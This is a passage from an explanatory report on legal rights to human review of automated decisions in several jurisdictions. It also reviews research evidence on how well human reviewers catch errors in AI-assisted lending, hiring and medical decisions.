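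The act doesn't specify how detailed the reasons must be. Under the August draft of the implementing rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a bare reference to "internal standards or policies" was not enough, but "credit score and length of employment" was. That would tell the electrician almost nothing, since her score is low because of a debt she has never heard of. More usefully, the draft let her find out the name of every source, including the original source behind a data broker. Those names would lead her to the bureau, and from there to the creditor.

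She can then ask the lender how to correct the entry. The act covers factual errors but not opinions, predictions or scores, so she can dispute the debt but not the score of 540 that the system calculated from it. Correcting the debt doesn't by itself reopen the decision. Under the August draft, a lender that had refused someone for incomplete information could ignore anything new until the person requested a review. She would do best to send her proof with her request for review, and to dispute the debt with the bureau as well, because otherwise the next lender will receive the same file.

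Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, but that they are not yet final. A firm must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. An applicant refused on 4 January might therefore learn of the refusal on 3 February, request a review the same day, and get an answer on 20 March, when the van she wanted to buy would probably be gone.

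The reviewer may approve the loan, change its terms or refuse again. If the lender ignores the electrician's request, she has to rely on the attorney general, who until 2030 must usually give the lender 60 days to fix the problem before suing.

### What each law lets people ask for

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Solely automated decisions that rely on a contract or consent | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a chance to contest |
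| UK, Article 22C | All solely automated significant decisions that use personal data | The same, plus information about the decision |
| Colorado, section 6-1-1705 | Adverse outcomes that a system materially influenced | Help with correcting data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| California | Significant decisions made without human involvement | An opt-out beforehand or an appeal afterwards, with exceptions |
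| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decisions about platform workers that a system takes or supports | An explanation and a review |

The GDPR gives an organisation one month to respond to a request, and the organisation can extend this by two months if the request is complex. Where a national law authorises the automated decision, Article 22(3) does not apply, and that law must provide its own safeguards. The UK's Article 22C covers these decisions too. It sets no deadline, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets ministers add one by regulation.

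Under the same act, the police and other law enforcement bodies may withhold the safeguards from someone, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A suspect who doesn't know about the decision therefore gets a human review automatically, while an ordinary loan applicant has to request one.

Platform workers have the strongest right to human review, under the EU's Platform Work Directive. A platform that suspends a driver's account must give the driver written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. If the driver asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to give a precise written reply. It must correct a decision that infringed the driver's rights, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. The directive also covers decisions that an automated system only supports, so a platform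 can't avoid the review by having an employee confirm the suspension.

California's opt-out works differently because people have to use it before they know the result. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business must tell people about the technology before or when it collects their data, and explain how it would decide about someone who opts out. A business that offers the human appeal does not have to offer the opt-out.

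Most firms will probably choose the appeal because it costs less. If one in twenty of the lender's 1,200 daily applicants opted out, underwriters would have to assess 60 applications from scratch, which takes 12 hours at 12 minutes each. If one in twenty of the 360 declined applicants appealed, the 18 reviews would take under four hours. For applicants the choice is less clear. An opt-out spares them a wrong refusal in the first place, but few people have any reason to distrust a system that hasn't yet refused them. (The electrician might get neither from a Californian lender, given the exemption for data under federal financial privacy law.)

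Colorado's right to human review is limited in some areas where people might most expect it. Insurers already covered by the state's separate law on insurance algorithms count as complying. Health-care providers operating in Colorado and most health plans are exempt except when they make employment decisions. A patient refused a scan would usually have to rely on other appeal rights.

### When a Colorado firm can decline

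Colorado requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. The adopted rules set out when a firm may decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). They also expressly apply the act to loan servicing and debt collection, so a borrower may be able to ask for a review if an automated system sends their account to collectors.

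The phrase could matter more to the lender if requests increased. The lender declines 360 people a day, and its 18 daily reviews take about 60% of one underwriter's productive time, which it could hardly call unreasonable. If half of the declined applicants asked for a review, it would need six underwriters and would have a stronger argument. But the cost also depends on how the firm built its process. If a lender never stored the evidence behind its scores, every review would be expensive, and excusing it for that reason would reward poor record-keeping.

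A firm might instead deny that the system influenced the decision, since the right to review arises only if it did. The adopted rules make this harder. As Staney describes them, they presume material influence if the system produced a score, ranking or similar output and someone at the firm looked at it before or during the decision. To rebut the presumption, the firm needs evidence that the decision-maker analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A record of decisions that departed from the system's output also helps. In the rules' example, a firm could probably rebut the presumption if its hiring manager interviewed every candidate and read their work samples, but not if the manager simply hired the top name on the list.

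Crenshaw argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption in the October draft went beyond the act and should be narrower. A firm can find it hard to prove that a score it displayed made no difference, but it would be even harder for an applicant, who has no access to the firm's records, to prove that it did. Under the rule, an applicant also loses the right to a second review if the firm proves that the first underwriter read everything, even though that underwriter never heard from her.

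Crenshaw wanted at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties. The department had offered only a statement, not binding on later decisions, that enforcement would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Consumer groups including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pressed for stronger rules. The dispute has limited practical effect for now because the court order in xAI's case still suspends enforcement.

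### Why a review depends on an explanation

An applicant who knows only that she scored 540 can ask for a full review but can't point the reviewer to a specific problem. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the researcher Kerry Thornhill filed on the Colorado rules, argues that people must be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. Otherwise the reviewer has the same file as before and no new reason to doubt it.

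In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much an organisation must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The applicant asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which people subject to automated decisions are entitled to under Article 15 of the GDPR.

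The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data. A detailed account of every step isn't enough, and neither is a formula, because most people cannot understand one. The court suggested that explaining how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough. Telling the electrician what the underwriter's screen shows, that she would have scored 615 without the unpaid debt, would let her know exactly what to dispute without revealing how the model works in general.

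Such an explanation can still mislead if the firm chooses the comparison. A lender could truthfully tell her that an extra €400 of monthly income would have got her the loan, and she might spend a year trying to earn it. A useful explanation therefore has to start with the facts that counted most against her, whether or not she could change them.

Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Austria could not decide the outcome in advance with a law that generally denied access whenever it would expose a business secret. In Colorado, a firm may withhold a trade secret if it tells the consumer it has done so. The August draft required developers to give deployers a substitute that met the act's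 requirements without revealing the secret. Neither text requires a neutral party to examine the secret before the firm withholds it.

Article 15 covers solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using the output of most high-risk systems on the Act's list. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain from the deployer a clear explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

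If a recruiter rejects a candidate after reading both the CV and a ranking, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't help the candidate, but Article 86 of the AI Act would entitle them to an explanation. The employer would not have to reconsider, so the candidate would have to use the explanation under another law, such as a ban on discrimination. The right to an explanation also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and it probably has little practical effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

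### Who asks for a review

The best figures on how people use such rights come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that cover many older and disabled Americans. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for advance approval of care in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals. The insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

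The people who appealed were not a random sample, so the figures don't show that about 80% of all the refusals were wrong. People with a good case, or with a doctor willing to write a letter, have more reason to appeal than people whose requests clearly fell outside the plan.

The successful appeals amount to about 380,000 refusals, or 9.3% of the total. If every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, the error rate was 9.3%. If all of them were wrong, it was about 98%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about who appeals. Let *r* be the share of appeals that succeed, and suppose that wrong refusals are *k* times as likely to attract an appeal as correct ones. If insurers overturn exactly the wrong refusals, the error rate *e* among all refusals satisfies

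*e* / (1 − *e*) = *r* / (*k* × (1 − *r*))

| How much likelier people are to appeal a wrong refusal | Error rate among all refusals | Share of wrong refusals that anyone appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 81% | 12% |
| 5 times | 46% | 20% |
| 10 times | 29% | 31% |
| 20 times | 17% | 54% |

The same appeal statistics fit every row. To find out which row is closest to the truth, someone would have to examine a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

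The refusals that insurers overturn are also probably not exactly the ones that were wrong. Some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, so the original refusal may have been reasonable on the evidence then available. The figures cover refusals by people as well as by software, so they don't measure the accuracy of any automated system.

Still, in every row of the table except the last, most wrong refusals stand because nobody challenges them. A right that people must invoke will favour those with time, confidence or professional help. A clear notice and a simple form can lead more people to ask for a review, but they won't help a patient too ill to read the letter.

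### Should people have a right to a human decision?

One argument for a right to human review is based on respect. When an institution refuses someone something important, that person should be able to respond to someone who can understand them and has to answer. On this view, a person refused without being heard has a legitimate complaint even if the refusal was correct. The argument supports a right to a hearing more clearly than a requirement that a human make the initial decision, and it does not support review by someone who signs off without reading the case.

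A more practical argument for human review is that a system can use only the facts its designers chose to collect, which may leave out unusual circumstances. Suppose an applicant missed three loan payments while in hospital and has paid on time ever since. The lender's data has no field for the hospital stay, so the system treats the applicant like anyone else with three missed payments. A person can consider the explanation, ask for a discharge letter, and judge whether the same thing is likely to happen again.

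The law professor Aziz Huq rejects a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Human decisions can be as opaque and biased as automated ones, and Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Such a right would protect many people who never appeal, but it wouldn't have helped the electrician get her loan. If 30% of people with files like hers fail to repay, a predicted risk of 30% is perfectly calibrated but still wrong about her, because the file describes someone else.

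People also judge inconsistently. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes an audit at an insurance company in which pairs of underwriters priced the same cases. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55%. Two applicants with identical grounds for appeal could get different answers depending on who reviewed them. For loans, an appeal that can only improve the applicant's position limits the damage, because a harsh reviewer leaves her no worse off than the system did. This protection is not enough where places are scarce, because somebody else may lose an interview if a generous reviewer adds one candidate to a shortlist of 20.

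Reviews on request can be worth their cost, at least while few people ask for them. With the figures used for approval gates, a review pays for itself when the chance of an error exceeds about 5.8%. If six of the lender's 18 daily appeals succeed, a third of the appealed decisions were worth changing. Applicants have in effect picked out the doubtful cases at no cost to the lender. This advantage would shrink if software let everyone produce a plausible appeal in seconds, because lenders would then have to sort the appeals before reading them.

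Lenders also argue that case-by-case review can harm fair lending. A fixed scoring rule treats identical files identically, and a lender can test it for unequal effects on different groups before using it. Human review brings back discretion, so reviewers may believe one applicant's story and doubt another's. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues found some support for this concern in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), a study of the US government's pandemic loans to small firms. After traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned businesses. However, those banks bore no credit risk, and the study compared ways of handling applications, not reviews after a refusal.

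Even impartial reviewers can produce unequal results if one group asks for review more often than another. Suppose a lender declines 200 applicants in each of two groups and wrongly declines the same share of applicants in both. If 20 people in the first group and 8 in the second ask for review, and reviewers overturn half of the decisions they see, the first group gains 10 loans and the second gains 4.

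Removing the right to review would make the groups more equal by leaving all 14 wrong refusals in place. A lender would do better to give reviewers written grounds for changing a decision, compare the reviewers' decisions across groups, and invite everyone with the same kind of doubtful record to send evidence. It should also test the score, because a rule that treats identical files the same way can still disadvantage a group whose files contain more mistakes.

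The remaining objection is that another machine might be a better second reviewer than a person. Software could compare the electrician's date of birth across the lender's, bureau's and creditor's records in a moment, and its accuracy would not decline over the working day. Like a human reviewer, it would need records beyond the bureau's file.

Under Colorado's adopted rules, according to Staney, AI "may not assist" in the review at all. The ban prevents a firm from presenting a second automated refusal as a human one. If it also covers tools that only find discrepancies between documents, it goes too far, because a reviewer without them may miss evidence that would have helped the applicant. A narrower rule could require a person to hear the applicant and decide, but allow software to search the records and flag conflicts as long as it doesn't propose an outcome.

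## How well human reviewers catch errors

Every check described so far, from the approval gate to the appeal, depends on a reviewer noticing errors. In the lender's calculations, underwriters were assumed to catch 60% of wrong declines. Researchers have measured such rates mostly in medicine, where reviewers often catch a smaller share of errors, although the rate depends heavily on the task and on how the system presents its output.

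### Trusting too much and trusting selectively

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer may follow a wrong output despite contrary evidence, as when an underwriter confirms the decision to decline the electrician even though her form contradicts the bureau's file. A reviewer may also overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm.

People can also trust a system too little. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for a general reluctance to follow computed advice. In selective distrust, the reviewer accepts outputs that fit their own beliefs and rejects the others. An underwriter who considers self-employed people unreliable might confirm a self-employed electrician's decline at a glance but override a self-employed plumber's approval. The underwriter's override rate would look normal despite this bias.

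Researchers measure these tendencies with cases whose answers are known. They show people correct outputs for some cases and wrong outputs for others, and ideally also have people decide without the system. Suppose underwriters judge 80% of applications correctly on their own, 90% when the system's suggestion is right, and 40% when it is wrong. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, they judge 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5% correctly, so the system helps overall. But of the five applications in every 100 that the system gets wrong, the underwriters now judge two correctly, whereas alone they would have judged four correctly, assuming these cases are no harder than the rest. With these figures, the system improves overall accuracy only if its error rate is below 20%.

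Average accuracy can rise while reviewers become worse at catching the system's mistakes. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses simple agreement with the system to measure automation bias. That measure is as ambiguous as the override rate.

### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment to test whether 1,411 personnel and banking professionals who make such decisions at work would correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

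The researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. They then trained two kinds of system to predict each "applicant's" performance, which was already known from these tasks. A "generic" system had gender and nationality among its inputs, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a somewhat lesser degree. A "fair" system left out both inputs.

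Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants and earned money according to how well one of their choices had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair system and a third had the generic one. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very much. Even when the system graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the system.

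The professionals relied only weakly on the AI, but its bias still affected their choices. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic system, they favoured men. Their own stated preferences also affected their choices, by about the same amount with or without a system.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic one more often when it agreed with them. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

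The experiment supports that conclusion for this kind of oversight, but its conditions made oversight difficult. The professionals saw the same few facts as the system, so they had no bank statement or credit file to check for mistakes. They also earned more by picking the better performer, regardless of the effect on fairness. In interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment, participants described similar pressures in their real jobs, where they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An employer that wants its staff to resist a discriminatory ranking would have to tell them so and stop rewarding them for following it.

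### Wrong advice in medicine

Medical experiments more often find plain automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several of them, including a much-cited 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

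A second experiment tested what happens when a system misses something. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while a camera tracked their eyes. The table compares how often readers got a case right in the two studies.

| Readers | Comparison | Right without the AI's error | Right with the AI's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Correct or wrong suggestion | 79.7% | 19.8% |
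| Moderately experienced radiologists | Correct or wrong suggestion | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Correct or wrong suggestion | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Health service readers | Cancers the AI missed, read without or with it | 71% | 39% |

If the lender's underwriters caught only 39% of errors instead of 60%, the chance of error at which a review pays for itself would rise from 5.8% to about 8.9%. But these percentages probably exaggerate the problem in daily work. No patient's treatment depended on the readings, and the simulated product in the 2023 study was wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use. That study also did not have the radiologists read the same images without a suggestion.

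People also behave differently in an experiment. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports on 758 examinations that radiologists had once read in ordinary screening, where they caught 61% of the cancers. In the experiment, where half the examinations showed cancer, radiologists caught 81% of the same cancers without AI but raised far more false alarms.

With AI, these radiologists caught only 75% of the cancers, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. The AI led to 23 more missed cancers and 71 fewer false alarms, or 48 fewer errors in total. But if a missed cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, the results were worse overall.

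Doctors also defer to advice from people. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or from a human expert. A second underwriter who reads a colleague's opinion first may therefore be as easily misled as one who reads a score first.

### Doctors with language models

A language model's written diagnosis is harder to check than a mark on an X-ray because it comes with reasons that may be fluent but wrong. Two recent trials tested doctors with such advice.

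*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the model's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases.

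Doctors offered sound advice from a model scored 84.9% for their reasoning, while those offered advice that was flawed in three of six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, its scores on the other three were lower by an average of about 28 points. Consulting the model was voluntary, so the doctors could have avoided its errors by ignoring it.

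*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a way to reduce automation bias in 2026. Seventy-two trained doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three other language models from different families produced the ratings. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

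The doctors in both trials worked on written cases in which half the advice was wrong, so neither trial measures the size of the effect in a clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a trial with real patients. It compared notes written by specialists who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by specialists who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a serious error, since the researchers did not plant any.

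### When a person and a system work together

A reviewer who catches some errors can still make decisions worse overall by overriding correct outputs. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks such as writing showed gains.

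For oversight, the most important comparison is between the human and the system working together and whichever of them is better alone. If underwriters are right 80% of the time, the system 90%, and the two together 87%, the underwriters do better with the system's help, but the result is less accurate than the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations gained when people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. Wilson and colleagues point out that improving a model may therefore make the combination's results worse.

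Reduced effort may be part of the explanation. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 CVs. Recruiters with a high-quality AI were less accurate than those with a lower-quality one. The recruiters with the better AI also spent less time on each CV and accepted its choice more often.

Models have improved a great deal since most of these experiments. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The models now in use are much stronger than GPT-4, so when the model and the doctor have the same information, giving the doctor the final say will more often lower accuracy than raise it.

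That condition often fails in lending. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analysed loans to small businesses at a company where officers decide using an AI's recommendations. The officers added more to profits when they collected "soft" information, which does not fit into a form, and less when they were tired, distrusted algorithms in general, or had interests that diverged from the company's. These are associations in company records, not experimental results, but they fit the electrician's case, in which an underwriter could learn something the system doesn't know by telephoning her but not by rereading her bureau file.

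Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Experienced doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI detection system. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. This is rare direct evidence of the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues fear. However, the study compared only the three months before the introduction with the three months after, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

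### The Swedish mammography trial

The most successful combination of human reviewers and AI on record comes from breast screening, and it did not require anyone to approve the AI's verdict. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

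*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes screening in which AI software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The software reduced the number of readings by 44%, which implies that roughly nine in ten examinations went to a single reader.

A radiologist still looked at every image. If the AI scored a cancer as low risk, one radiologist read the image instead of two, whereas nobody reads a loan application that a system wrongly sorts into the unreviewed pile. The radiologist could also check a marked area quickly by looking at it. Sánchez suggests that this quick check is why AI helps in such tasks and not in open-ended diagnosis, where checking a conclusion takes about as much reasoning as reaching it. No trial has yet tested that explanation.

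Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those found either at screening or before the next round. In earlier results from the same trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Between rounds, a further 1.55 per 1,000 surfaced in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. So screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards, and that 0.2 difference could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed until a later screening. Some might never have harmed the woman, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

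A lender could divide the work the same way, with one underwriter reading all 360 daily declines and a second reading the riskiest tenth. That would take 396 reviews a day, instead of the 720 needed for two people to read every file. But Sweden saved work because it already used two readers. A lender that now issues declines without any review would have to hire underwriters. It would also find it harder to learn whether they had helped, because lending has no equivalent of a biopsy to show which refused applicants would have repaid.

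### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that human oversight requirements can do harm. They rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms, and Green found that the evidence mostly contradicts it. A requirement that doesn't work still reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a flawed system that it could not otherwise defend. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green calls this a loophole that lets agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

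The blame then falls on the reviewer. When a benefits official approves a wrong refusal, the agency can describe it as the official's mistake, even though other people chose the system, the screen and how many files the official reviews each day. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites.

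Green would replace the requirement with a burden of proof on agencies. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could refuse to approve the system.

An agency can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among old files. If they catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 61% and 79%. If one file in 20 contains an error, the reviewers have to read 2,000 files, which takes 400 hours at 12 minutes each. At a more realistic rate of one in 100, the test takes 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. A national benefits agency can spare that much staff time, but a small town might not be able to. Several towns that buy the same system could share a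 test, provided that their reviewers work under similar conditions.

A government that wants to save money could also use Green's evidence to justify removing the reviewers instead of the system. Green's first step is meant to prevent this by requiring the agency to defend the algorithm itself, not only the oversight. Without that step, acting on the argument could leave people worse off.

Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for advertising a human in the loop to make a system look safe, much as greenwashing makes a product look environmentally friendly. The phrase "in the loop" comes partly from engineering, where a control loop carries information from a sensor to an operator and instructions back to the machine. In everyday speech, it means only that someone is kept informed. A company can use the phrase in this everyday sense while letting customers believe that the human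 helps control the system. Wilson and colleagues consider such a claim likely to be humanwashing if the human has no evident effect on decisions. Their paper does not measure how common the practice is, but the Cigna doctors who signed denials in 1.2 seconds would be a fair example.

Johann Laux accepts much of the evidence against individual reviewers but draws a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Laux argues that democracies have long designed their institutions on the assumption that officials may be fallible or badly motivated. Officials serve limited terms, decide important matters in groups, and give reasons for their decisions, which courts can overturn. Laux proposes treating overseers of AI the same way. A lender could rotate underwriters, have a separate team examine overrides, and let applicants challenge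 the result.

This counters the claim that oversight must fail because individuals do, but it doesn't provide the evidence Green demands. Nobody has tested whether Laux's principles raise the share of errors an organisation catches. Members of a group can all miss the same error, and Robodebt happened even though Australia had courts, tribunals and an ombudsman throughout. The two proposals are complementary, though. An agency could design its oversight on Laux's principles and then have to show, as Green wants, that the design catches planted errors.

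*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects that this debate focuses on the person operating the system. It argues that people subject to a decision also need the opportunity to understand, question and reshape it. A reviewer who caught every error would still not give them that opportunity.

### Which remedies have measured effects

Training has the weakest evidence behind it relative to how often laws require it. All the doctors in the two language-model trials had received training in AI, and wrong advice still misled them. Neither trial had an untrained group, so training may have reduced this effect without preventing it. Experience with the task helped in the mammogram study. Very experienced radiologists rejected wrong suggestions about twice as often as beginners, but still followed them more than half the time.

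Explaining a system's recommendations can improve or worsen reviewers' decisions. In a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. The system's recommendations did not significantly improve their choices, and wrong recommendations with a simple explanation led to worse choices than no recommendation. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a field experiment at an Asian microloan company in which evaluators made better decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both explanations and a large amount of information about the applicant. The difference may be that these evaluators could check the explanation against other information, which an underwriter who sees only "Main factor: unpaid debt" cannot do.

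Some direct evidence, mostly from outside the workplace, supports delaying the system's answer. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to reduce this effect with 199 people who had to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Participants either decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited for it, or had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked the more effective designs less. In another screening study, radiologists did not see the AI's results, and any examination that the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion. This approach found more cases than two radiologists did without the AI, but the AI also acted as an extra reader, so the gain can't be attributed to hiding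 its results.

The 2026 trial with coloured lights measured a benefit from warnings about particular cases, but the researchers tested the lights together with the general accuracy figure, so it isn't clear which of them helped. Such warnings also depend on the models that produce them. If the three models rated the electrician's decline from the same faulty bureau file, the light would probably be green.

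In a field experiment by Tian Lu, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically, according to Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Unlike the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, officers in a lending company can look further into an application.

Whether accountability improves human review depends on what reviewers are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people using a flight simulation made fewer automation-bias errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Chen and colleagues similarly found that loan officers' soft information was more valuable when the company judged them on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved. Reviewers who answer only for speed have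 an incentive to check less carefully.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Poland's job centres had required extra effort of this kind by asking clerks for a written justification only when they rejected the computer's profile.

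## Where the frameworks agree and differ

Most governments that regulate consequential automated decisions rely on human reviewers, despite evidence that reviewers miss many errors. These governments disagree about which decisions need review and whether it should happen before the decision, after it, or only when someone complains. The laws described so far come mostly from Europe and North America, and several other countries have made different choices.

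### Brazil and Asia

Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally let people ask for a human to review a decision based solely on automated processing. The government removed the requirement that the reviewer be human before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause, arguing that it would make many start-ups' business plans unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. Brazilians can still request a review under Article 20, but the reviewer may be another program. If a lender reran the electrician's application on the same bureau file, she would score 540 again. Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies, would restore human review for high-risk systems.

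Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies to automated decisions with a major effect on someone's rights and interests. The person can demand an explanation and can reject a decision made only by automated means. The article doesn't specify what happens after the person rejects it. For example, a loan applicant who rejects an automated denial still has no loan and no express right to have a person reconsider the application.

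South Korea has both a product law and an individual right. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses to arrange human supervision of "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening and hiring, and to keep records of their safety measures. Under a separate privacy rule from 2024, people can ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision and in some cases refuse it. If they refuse, the organisation must set the decision aside or have a person redo it, unless it has good reason not to.

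Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires that people be able to supervise high-risk systems and intervene in them. Japan's 2025 act on promoting AI sets no penalties and gives no right to human review, although voluntary guidelines for businesses recommend human involvement.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 also gives people no right to human review, but it requires an organisation to ensure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent if the organisation is likely to use it to make a decision about someone. For the electrician, that duty addresses the cause of the problem more directly than a review by someone who sees only her score. Most of the act's duties take effect in May 2027, 18 months after the implementing rules were issued.

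### International texts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Where an AI system significantly affects human rights, states that join must give affected people access to effective procedural safeguards. They must also ensure that people get enough information to contest decisions that the system made or substantially informed. The explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of a safeguard, so a state could also comply in other ways. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council members, to enter into force, and it binds only states that ratify it.

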